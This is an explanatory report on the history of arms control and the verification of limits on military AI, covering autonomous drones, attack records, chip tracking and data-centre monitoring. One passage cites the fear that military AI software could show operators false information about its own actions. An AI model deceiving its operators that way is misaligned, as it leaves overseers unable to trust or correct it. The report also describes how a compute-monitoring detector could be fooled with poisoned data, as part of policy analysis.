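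One agreement froze the number of missile launchers. The United States could keep 1,054 on land and up to 710 on submarines, while the Soviet Union could keep about 1,600 on land and up to 950 on submarines. The United States accepted lower numbers because it was ahead in bombers, which the freeze did not cover, and in fitting several warheads to a single missile. The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each side 100 interceptors at each of two sites, and from 1974 at only one. It limited these defenses because a state that could shoot down most incoming missiles might dare to strike first.

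Satellites could not see inside a missile's nose cone, so the freeze did not limit warheads. The American Minuteman III carried three, and one version of the Soviet SS-18 carried up to ten. Over the next decade both sides added thousands of warheads without breaking the agreement, much as navies had built cruisers after the Washington treaty.

Large objects were much harder to hide. In 1983 American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, farther inside the country than the ABM Treaty allowed. Soviet officials said it was for tracking spacecraft, but in 1989 they admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. In December 2001 the United States gave notice that it would leave the treaty to build missile defences against countries such as North Korea, and it left in June 2002.

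### When inspectors became acceptable

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors visited bases at short notice, and each side kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage was so similar to that of a banned missile that satellites could not have told the two stages apart.

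Coe and Vaynman argue that governments agreed to inspections in the rare cases where they judged the trade-off between inspection and secrecy to be mild. Abolishing a whole class of missile leaves fewer secrets to protect at its bases, but those bases held the same secrets in 1983, when earlier talks on the missiles collapsed. The biggest change was that Mikhail Gorbachev came to power wanting to reduce military spending and tension with the West. The theory allows for this, since exposure is dangerous only if a rival might exploit it, but it is harder to test if a change of leader can turn a severe trade-off into a mild one.

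American behaviour in 1987 is better evidence for the theory. Washington had demanded that inspectors be able to go anywhere at any time. Once Moscow showed it might agree, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right at American defence plants, and they dropped the demand.

Inspections also made it possible to limit warheads. Under New START, signed in 2010, inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and count its warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design.

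| Agreement | Main limit on each side | Means of checking | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I freeze, 1972 | Missile launchers near existing numbers | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | 200 interceptors, later 100 | Satellites | United States left in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | Satellites and inspections | United States left in 2019 |
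| START, 1991 | 6,000 warheads, by agreed counting rules | Satellites and inspections | Expired in 2009 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 1,700–2,200 deployed warheads | None of its own | Replaced in 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads, by its own counting rules | Satellites and inspections | Expired in February 2026 |

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. In January 2026 it had 12,187, according to estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reported in Space War's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*. Treaties explain only part of this 83 percent fall. The end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for such large arsenals, and in 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each promised to withdraw thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty or inspections.

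None of these agreements ended because of undetected cheating. The United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which it had detected years earlier. It also complained that the treaty did not limit China, which had built many missiles of the same range.

### After New START

New START was failing well before it expired. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and a month later a senior diplomat said Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). Russia said it would still respect the treaty's numerical limits. The United States could count launchers by satellite, but without inspectors it had no comparable way to count the warheads on them.

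New START expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, describe a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a replacement. The six months ended without a replacement. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Moscow had offered to extend the old limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

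On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen, China, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. The statement also gave no timetable. Vladimir Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

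The one small sign of movement was that Xi Jinping's statement before the meeting did not repeat China's long-standing condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates. But Trump told Fox News that the Chinese would stop building only if he gave up 2,000 weapons, which he said would be hard for him to do.

Adding China makes a limit on nuclear warheads much harder to agree on. Suppose the United States insists on as many warheads as Russia and China have together, while Russia insists on as many as the United States. If Russia has 1,500 and China has 600, the United States needs 2,100, so Russia also needs 2,100, and the United States then needs 2,700. The two demands are compatible only if China has no warheads. A three-way limit would therefore require at least one government to accept less than it would probably like.

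SIPRI's latest figures are for January, which is too early to show the effect of the treaty's expiry. SIPRI already expected the long decline in warheads to reverse, because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads more slowly and states are deploying new ones faster.

### How far the bomb has spread

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and in return gets access to civilian nuclear power. The five also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but many other parties think they have broken that promise.

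India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not admit it. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. No other state has left. Nine states now have nuclear weapons. While governments were negotiating the treaty, many people expected 25 to 30 within a few decades, according to Scharre and Lamberth.

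Those forecasts are a weak benchmark, since they might have been wrong even without a treaty. The change in pace is more informative. Six states, probably including Israel, built a bomb in the 25 years before 1970, about one every four years. India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did so in the next 56 years, one every 14 years. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before it joined the treaty in 1991.

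The treaty probably contributed to the slowdown, but so did other things. The states with the most money and the strongest motives had mostly built their bombs already. The United States protected allies such as West Germany and Japan, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons programmes in the 1970s. Scharre and Lamberth also stress that nuclear weapons are difficult to build. A 1987 informal agreement to restrict exports of missile technology has done much less to stop the spread of drones, because many more countries and companies can make them.

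Inspections under the NPT also had a serious gap. Until the 1990s, inspectors mainly checked sites that governments had declared, so Iraq could pursue a bomb at other sites while remaining a party in good standing. Inspectors learned how far Iraq had got only after the Gulf War. Since 1997, countries have been able to accept stronger rules that give inspectors wider access.

### Germs and gas

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons but set up no inspections. A party that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little use for biological ones.

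The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, many of them for a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but Western governments learned the programme's full scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

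In the 1990s the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would be unlikely to catch cheating and might expose its defences against germ weapons and its companies' trade secrets. The trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets is severe here because a small laboratory can grow dangerous bacteria in equipment that also makes vaccines, and staff can sterilise it before a visit.

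Scharre and Lamberth classify the convention as generally successful, with some exceptions. That seems generous, since the Soviet Union ran the largest germ weapons programme in history while it was a party. The classification is easier to defend if it refers only to use, because there is no well-established case of a party using biological weapons in battle.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went much further than the 1925 promise not to use gas first. Parties had to declare and destroy their stocks, and inspectors from a new organisation in The Hague watched them do it. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that parties had declared. The inspectors also visit chemical factories, where companies may cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. This lets inspectors check for weapons while limiting what they learn about the industry's many secrets.

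Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013. It joined weeks later, under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it kept some of its capacity. UN-backed investigators found the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 and for several chlorine attacks. Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate. Inspectors had removed most of Syria's arsenal, but the Security Council could not agree to punish Syria for using the rest. Baruch had foreseen this problem, but nobody has found a solution that great powers will accept.

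### Blinding lasers and landmines

In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. No army had used one widely, but China was already offering one for sale. The ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. It has no inspections, but no state is known to have broken it in war.

The ban on blinding lasers also restricts armies little. They may still use lasers to guide bombs or to dazzle enemy soldiers temporarily. They may also still shoot enemy soldiers, and Scharre and Lamberth admit that it is not obvious why being blinded is worse than being killed. The protocol prohibits weapons by their purpose, without specifying a wavelength or power, so new kinds of laser have not made it obsolete. But it does not prohibit blinding that is incidental to a permitted use. Scharre and Lamberth suspect that if such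 accidents became common in a war, armies would soon start blinding people deliberately.

Landmines were a much harder case because many armies relied on them. A 1980 CCW protocol restricted how armies could use mines but failed to prevent widespread harm to civilians. When members met in 1995 to strengthen it, only 14 countries supported a ban, and the consensus rule let the rest block one. Campaigners and sympathetic governments, led by Canada, moved the negotiations outside the CCW. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa. By 2022 it had 164 parties, and states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million anti-personnel mines.

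The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but it influenced American policy for a time. In 2014 the United States promised not to use these mines outside Korea, but in 2024 it supplied them to Ukraine.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine has led several members to leave the Ottawa Treaty. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left, with Poland's withdrawal taking effect last, on 20 February 2026. Finland plans to acquire one million landmines (Overton, *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, 2026). Monitors quoted in *Stebėtojai*, on the Lithuanian news site 15min.lt, call the departures the treaty's biggest test.

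The five had a reason to leave while at peace. A party may withdraw with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine cannot leave because it is at war, but says it has "suspended" the treaty. Canada, the UN and legal experts reply that the treaty does not allow suspension.

The mine ban has survived the departure of five of its more than 160 members, and the countries that remain have not started making mines again. But the five that left were among the members most likely to need mines. A state far from any enemy gives up little by staying, so its membership is weak evidence that the ban can restrain a government that fears attack. Landmine Monitor counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, the most since 2020.

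### What predicts success?

Scharre and Lamberth argue that such outcomes depend on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States want one when a weapon seems horrible and is not very useful. Whether they can make it work depends on four other conditions.

Whether a limit holds depends most on the weapon's **military value**. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, yet more states have given up gas because nuclear weapons are uniquely effective. Still, most armies have gone without gas even though it is useful, since the mere threat of it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks that impair their breathing, sight and aim.

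**Horror** includes cruelty to soldiers, danger to civilians and the risk of upsetting the balance of power. Judgements of cruelty depend heavily on history. Ancient bans on poison helped produce the modern ones, and one odd result is that police may use tear gas on a crowd but soldiers may not use it on an enemy.

**Clarity** lets each side know what the other has promised. Parties to the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, must "never under any circumstances" use these weapons. The exceptions are in the definitions. For instance, Australia made sure that the 2008 cluster ban would not cover an artillery shell it owned that releases two anti-tank charges. Scharre and Lamberth think complicated rules can work in peacetime, as they did in the nuclear treaties, but are much less likely to survive a war.

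The main weakness of the old submarine rules was that crews could not follow them without endangering themselves. Since 1972, bans on whole types of weapon have usually covered production and stocks as well as use, so an army that has destroyed its mines has none to lay in the first week of a war.

**Ability to verify** means that each side can see what the other is doing. Inspectors are one method, but satellites were enough for SALT I, and soldiers can see when an enemy uses a banned weapon on them.

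Most of the nuclear treaties needed only two states to agree, but a treaty limiting a weapon that many countries can make needs many signatories, including the weapon's main producers and users.

Whether a limit is legally binding appears to have very little effect on whether states comply with it. In the 1970s and 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union largely refrained from deploying anti-satellite weapons, although no treaty required them to. Scharre and Lamberth attribute compliance mainly to the fear that an enemy will respond in kind.

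These factors fit the past well, partly because Scharre and Lamberth chose them with the past in view. Some are hard to measure independently of whether a limit held. People may find a weapon horrible because a treaty has banned it, or judge it not very useful because armies gave it up.

Events since Scharre and Lamberth's study appeared in October 2022 are a better test of its factors. New START had clear limits, thorough inspections and only two parties, but it still lapsed. The factors can explain this afterwards, because China's growing arsenal raised the number of states needed for an agreement from two to three. They can also explain the withdrawals from the landmine treaty, because mines became more valuable to Russia's neighbours, and Scharre and Lamberth did warn that such countries might reconsider. But using the factors to predict how long a limit will last requires forecasting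 how they will change, which means forecasting international politics.

### Counting successes and failures

An appendix to the same study lists 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules on poisoned arrows to the cluster munitions ban, with a verdict on each. Grouping the verdicts gives:

| Verdict in 2022 | Before 1945 | Since 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, or generally so | 8 | 17 |
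| Partly successful | 0 | 3 |
| Worked for a time, or under threat | 3 | 3 |
| Failed or collapsed | 5 | 2 |
| Unknown | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 25 |

On these figures, 68 percent of the attempts since 1945 have generally worked, compared with half of the earlier attempts whose outcome is known. The 68 percent is now too high, because Scharre and Lamberth count the nuclear treaties from SALT I to New START as one success, which now belongs with the limits that worked for a time. Moving it there reduces the share to 64 percent, and moving the landmine ban as well would reduce it to 60 percent.

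The larger problem is the choice of cases. The list omits the Baruch Plan and the Cold War talks on reducing troops in central Europe, which ended in 1989 without an agreement, yet it includes a proposed ban on submarines that never came into force. Adding just ten failed proposals since 1945 would lower the original 68 percent to 49. The list also omits some important cases of restraint, above all the non-use of nuclear weapons in war since 1945.

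The cases also vary enormously in importance. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 appears twice, once for weapons of mass destruction in space and once for weapons on the moon, while five treaties on the largest nuclear arsenals share a single entry. Of the ten attempts since 1945 that Scharre and Lamberth call successful without qualification, seven concern places or methods that offered armies little:

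- weapons in Antarctica
- weapons on the moon
- nuclear weapons on the seabed
- weapons of mass destruction in space
- the use of the environment as a weapon
- fragments that X-rays cannot detect
- blinding lasers

Armies might have observed most of these limits without a treaty. Only the limits on the American and Russian arsenals clearly applied to weapons that both sides had built in huge numbers and wanted to keep.

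In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned that governments tend to sign agreements they already expect to keep, so a high rate of compliance may show only that the agreements required little. This also explains how most agreements on the list can be successes even though Coe and Vaynman find that arms control is rare. The tally is therefore fairly good evidence that modest limits last once states accept them, but poor evidence of how often rivals will agree to give up a weapon they value.

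## Can limits on military AI be checked?

Satellites could check the missile limits of 1972 because missile silos are easy to recognise. A drone that picks its own targets can look exactly like one that a person flies, and new software can make a piloted drone autonomous. Inspectors therefore can't check most limits on military AI just by looking at weapons. They would have to rely on evidence from the weapons' behaviour and wreckage, records of who ordered each attack, and the data centres that train large models. This evidence can be weaker for limits that states would gain little by breaking.

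### Why autonomy is hard to see

The same armed drone can attack while controlled remotely or by its own computer. Altmann (2024) explains in *Verification Is Possible* that the only difference is whether the software waits for a human command. Kallenborn (2025) adds in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that autonomy might be just a setting on a weapon that people normally steer.

Inspectors could ask to read the software, but armed forces would consider that much too intrusive. Even if the armed forces agreed and the inspectors found nothing wrong, a technician could upload an autonomous version soon afterwards. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, note that uploading software is far quicker than building another missile or enrichment plant. In 2021 an American government commission called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

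Some methods can reveal or prevent changes to software. *AI Verification*, published by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes hashing, a calculation that turns software into a short string of characters. Any change to the software produces a different string, so an inspector who kept the original string could detect the change. Lamberth and Scharre also suggest devices that would alert inspectors to every update, or building the permitted software permanently into a weapon's chips. But an ordinary update just before a conflict could look like cheating, and armies that change their drones every few months to get round enemy jamming would be unlikely to accept software they could not update.

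### Warships, uranium and AI

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains the problem using two properties of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military uses from the civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert civilian versions to military use. Integration is how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the economy.

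Low distinguishability means that inspectors need to see more. High integration means that they learn more secrets while looking, which worsens the transparency–security trade-off. Combining the two properties gives four cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Modest prospects, with few or no inspections: warships |
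| Hard to tell apart | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspections: fissile material | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, and probably AI |

Warships have heavy guns and armour that merchant ships lack. But navies use ships for almost everything, and an inspector in a shipyard could learn a lot about them. That helps explain why the naval treaties between the world wars had no inspections.

Checking limits on fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb, requires inspectors inside the plants, because the same plant can enrich uranium for civilian or military use. States accept these inspections partly because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors see little of either. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but they did not mention any risk to other military secrets.

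Limits on military AI are hard to check for two reasons. The difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in the code, and the same methods are spreading through both armies and industries. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control AI will face insurmountable challenges.

Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in the 1960s partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. Once both superpowers put their missiles in silos, missiles were easy to tell apart from spacecraft. Satellites became harder to tell apart from weapons. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

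The theory fits this history well, but its conclusion about AI is less certain than it sounds. Vaynman and Volpe classified the 29 historical cases themselves, and only five fell in the dead zone. AI was not among them. They also treat AI as one technology, although a limit could cover only one kind of AI, such as software that launches nuclear weapons, which would have very few uses. They suggest that states try to manage behaviour instead of capabilities, but admit that this means responding only after the damage is done.

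### Evidence from the weapons themselves

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that no instrument can show in advance what harm an AI model might do. They add that methods for studying the inner workings of models are too immature to give evidence that all experts would accept.

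Inspectors can use a weapon's physical traits to check compliance only if the rule applies whether or not the weapon is autonomous. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones. Inspectors could look for guns, bomb bays and attachment points without learning many secrets. But around 40 countries already had armed drones in 2024, and Altmann doubts that they will give them up. A state could also get around the ban by storing civilian drones and explosives separately and combining them when war came.

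Kallenborn argues that a drone without an AI chip is unlikely to be autonomous, but that finding a chip is weak evidence of autonomy, since a piloted drone may use one to steer itself in the final approach to its target.

Behaviour in battle can also reveal that a weapon is autonomous. A weapon probably has no pilot if it reacts faster than any person could, or if it is one of hundreds of drones that adapt together to events. Drones flying pre-programmed routes could look similar until something unexpected happened. A state could hide its weapons' speed by adding a delay, but it would then lose one of the main advantages of autonomy.

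Tests and exercises would show less. European states have long let foreign observers watch large manoeuvres, and Altmann proposes the same for armed drones. The observers would learn something about tactics and performance, but they could confirm only that the drones can work under human control, because the hosts could switch autonomy off for the day. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. Rules for behaviour that rivals regularly see, such as how autonomous ships act near other vessels, are more promising.

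Wreckage gives the best physical evidence, but only after an attack. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Ukrainian officers and experts, some of whom had examined the wreckage, found that the drone was autonomous.

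Investigators found no antenna and no link to an operator on the Russian drone that killed three Ukrainians, according to Staples (2026) in *The AI drone that killed on its own*. Staples writes that the Russians sent the drone to a petrol station, where its software picked out propane tanks, but the drone missed them and hit a wall. It carried a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets, Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. The object-recognition software was unencrypted, so investigators could read what it was looking for, according to Katola (2026) in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*.

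The investigators belong to one side in the war, but their conclusion is plausible. A missing antenna and software trained to recognise particular objects are together strong evidence that the drone chose its own target. The missing antenna alone would prove little, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need one. If the drone did choose its own target, the 2025 findings that full autonomy had not reached the battlefield are out of date.

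This was also an easy case. If the drone had carried an antenna, encrypted its software or destroyed its computer on impact, investigators might have learned very little.

### Records of who ordered an attack

Altmann thinks it is practically impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack autonomously. He and the physicist Mark Gubrud have proposed checking afterwards that a person ordered each attack. ICRAC's *Working Paper #2* (2018), from a group of scholars who campaign for robot arms control, calls for a universal norm that would demand such a decision every time. The checks would work as follows:

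1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands sent. The drone separately records when it fired.
2. Computers turn each record into a hash code with a time stamp. The control station immediately sends its code to the drone, which shows that the two were in contact.
3. An international organisation collects the codes, which reveal nothing about the records.
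4. Months later, it asks for the original records of some attacks and recalculates the codes. If they match, nobody has altered the records.

Random checks could detect violations even when they are rare. Suppose that 1 percent of the recorded attacks had no human decision behind them, and that the records would show this. Checking 300 attacks chosen at random would then have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one violation, however many attacks there had been.

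The obvious way to cheat is to leave an attack unrecorded. The victim could complain about an attack with no matching code, but would have to show whose drone it was. The records also could not prove that the operator thought before pressing the button, and this limitation matters most when software proposes targets faster than people can review them. The delay would protect current operations, but old video could still reveal how good a drone's sensors were.

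Armed forces already record many remote-controlled attacks, so the cost would be low. Drones that destroy themselves when they hit, as most FPV drones do, are a harder problem because their data would have to reach the control station before the attack, and jamming might prevent that. Altmann says the whole scheme still needs development and testing.

### Chips and data centres

Computing power is easier to observe than software because large models need thousands of specialised chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcing a limit into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding hidden ones, and making sure nobody misuses the chips in known data centres.

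New chips are the easiest to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, and three companies make the memory they need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Governments could follow each chip from the factory or, in the worst case, stop production.

Finding existing chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for.

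A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. A site with the power of 1,000 has cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's, and one with the power of 100 fits in a shipping container. In one test, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a state worked hard to hide them.

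Whether that matters depends on the cap. Proposals for a strict limit on training a model range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and training uses 40 percent of that, a hidden site would reach the limits in roughly these times:

| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
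| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A cap of 10²⁷ could therefore work even with quite large gaps in detection, while a small hidden site could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ within a month. But a given ability keeps requiring less computing power as methods become more efficient, so governments would have to keep lowering the cap.

Chips could also help verify their own location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes measuring how quickly a chip responds to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick response proves that the chip is near the server, but it doesn't show what the chip is doing.

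*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical traces of a forbidden computation, whereas nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. But sensors could detect a forbidden computation while it is running. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current that one chip drew while idle or running a finished model, then trained a detector on only these permitted patterns to flag anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

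The detector has two serious weaknesses. It relies on recordings containing only permitted work, and an operator who secretly adds a little training to them can stop it from detecting training later. In one test, adding 18 such samples to 340 clean ones completely hid one type of disguised training and caused no false alarms. The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate per chip, a site with 10,000 chips would have over 1,100 an hour. Inspectors could respond only to alarms from many chips at once, since large models train on thousands together, but Kimpson tested only one chip and a small model.

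Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a different device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. It would sit on the cables into a data centre and make hash codes of all the data that passed through. Inspectors could later ask for the data behind some of the codes, and a separate secure facility would check that data without showing it to them. The design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. The device would make it hard to send the results of secret training out of the data centre, but it would not prevent the training itself, and it would fail if someone could carry the results out of the building. Nobody has built it yet, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration device in a few months.

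*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could catch cheating that the others missed. Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology, but a state could silence or coach its staff. A state could also probably evade the technical layers unless much more research is done, including on tamper-proof enclosures, secure chip designs, and computing centres that both sides could guard together.

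Governments could send inspectors to data centres now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes adding surprise visits to suspicious sites, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Visits could expose companies' models and data, and that risk would be greater at military data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises governments not to put AI chips in sensitive military facilities, but the Pentagon is already asking Congress to fund military data centres.

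Even perfect checks on training would reveal little about weapons. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, and the drone in Zaporizhzhia used a computer made for hobbyists. Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting computing power only for military AI, which would spare civilian companies. They suspect computing power is more closely linked to risk in military systems than in AI generally, and call for research to test this. The idea may suit large planning systems, but inspectors would still have to distinguish military computing from civilian computing, which is the hardest distinction.

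### Three limits compared

States often accept limits they cannot check. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States made seventeen new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Tefera and colleagues regard unchecked agreements as fragile. They are probably right about weapons that states badly want, but a rule needs little checking if no state would gain by breaking it.

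In the repeated game, restraint was worth 3 points a year, and the detection rate needed to deter cheating rose with the payoff from arming alone. With invented payoffs for three possible limits, it gives:

| Limit | Payoff from cheating | What a rival could observe | Detection needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI authority to launch nuclear weapons | 3 or less | Almost nothing | None |
| No autonomous weapons that target people | 6 | Behaviour, wreckage, attack records | 33% |
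| Cap on training compute | 12 | Chip production, large data centres | 100% |

Lamberth and Scharre note that a rival probably could not observe AI's role in nuclear command. But a state with missiles hidden at sea has little to gain by letting software launch them, because its commanders can still retaliate after an attack. The software could also start a war by mistake. An automatic system might deter an attack on the country's leaders, but only if the enemy knew about it, so the state could not keep its violation of a limit secret.

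States that fear losing their leaders and weapons in a first strike might see more benefit in automating retaliation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union secretly built Perimeter, a system for retaliating even if its leaders had been killed, although by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision. The ban would be safest if each country's launch equipment physically required human action. That would also protect a government from its own software, which Fujimoto and Benz fear could show operators false information about what it was doing. The ban would not cover AI advice to the people who decide.

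**Autonomous weapons that target people.** Cheating would bring real military gains, since a drone that needs no pilot can attack despite jamming. Small-scale cheating would be hard to prove, but cheating on a large scale would leave a lot of wreckage to examine. Even if investigators could prove autonomy in only one of every 100 lost drones, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding proof after 300 losses. They would also need to show that the software targeted people rather than vehicles, and encryption could prevent them from doing so.

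A state could quickly break a ban on autonomous drones by updating their software, but a victim with similar software ready could respond just as quickly, so the cheat's advantage may not last. Like the Geneva Protocol on gas, such a ban could survive weak verification between equally capable states but would do little for a country that could not respond in kind. It would also be harder to keep than the Protocol, because commanders have more to gain from autonomous drones than they had from gas.

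A cap on **training compute** can be checked with better physical evidence than other limits, but it also requires the strongest evidence. If leaders believe that a more powerful model could give them lasting dominance, they may cheat even with a small chance of going undetected, and their rivals will know this. Current methods cannot rule out hidden sites with tens of thousands of chips. A high cap would reduce the problem because such sites would be too slow to matter, but it would still have to be low enough to prevent the danger.

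## Which states would gain from limits, and which would lose?

A government's weapons, budgets and doctrine give some idea of what it would gain by breaking a limit on military AI, which no government publishes. They are usually better evidence than its speeches, since almost every government says that people should stay in control of AI. On this evidence, the United States and China both want to keep most military uses of AI, though each has reasons to restrict a few. Ukraine, Russia and Israel would lose more from most limits because they have been using AI-enabled weapons in war. Most states with small AI forces would gain from limits, but some with a stronger enemy nearby would not.

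### The American strategy

On 12 January 2026 the head of the Pentagon, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to turn the US armed forces into an "AI-first warfighting force". It set up seven projects, three of which concern fighting directly:

- **Swarm Forge** looks for new ways to fight with AI and against it, tests them and expands the ones that work.
- **Agent Network** develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.
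- **Ender's Foundry** uses AI to simulate wars against enemies that also have AI.

Another project, GenAI.mil, offers leading commercial AI models to the Pentagon's three million staff. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Niall Ferguson (2026) credits these ideas to Shyam Sankar, a Palantir executive, but they are in the strategy that Hegseth signed.

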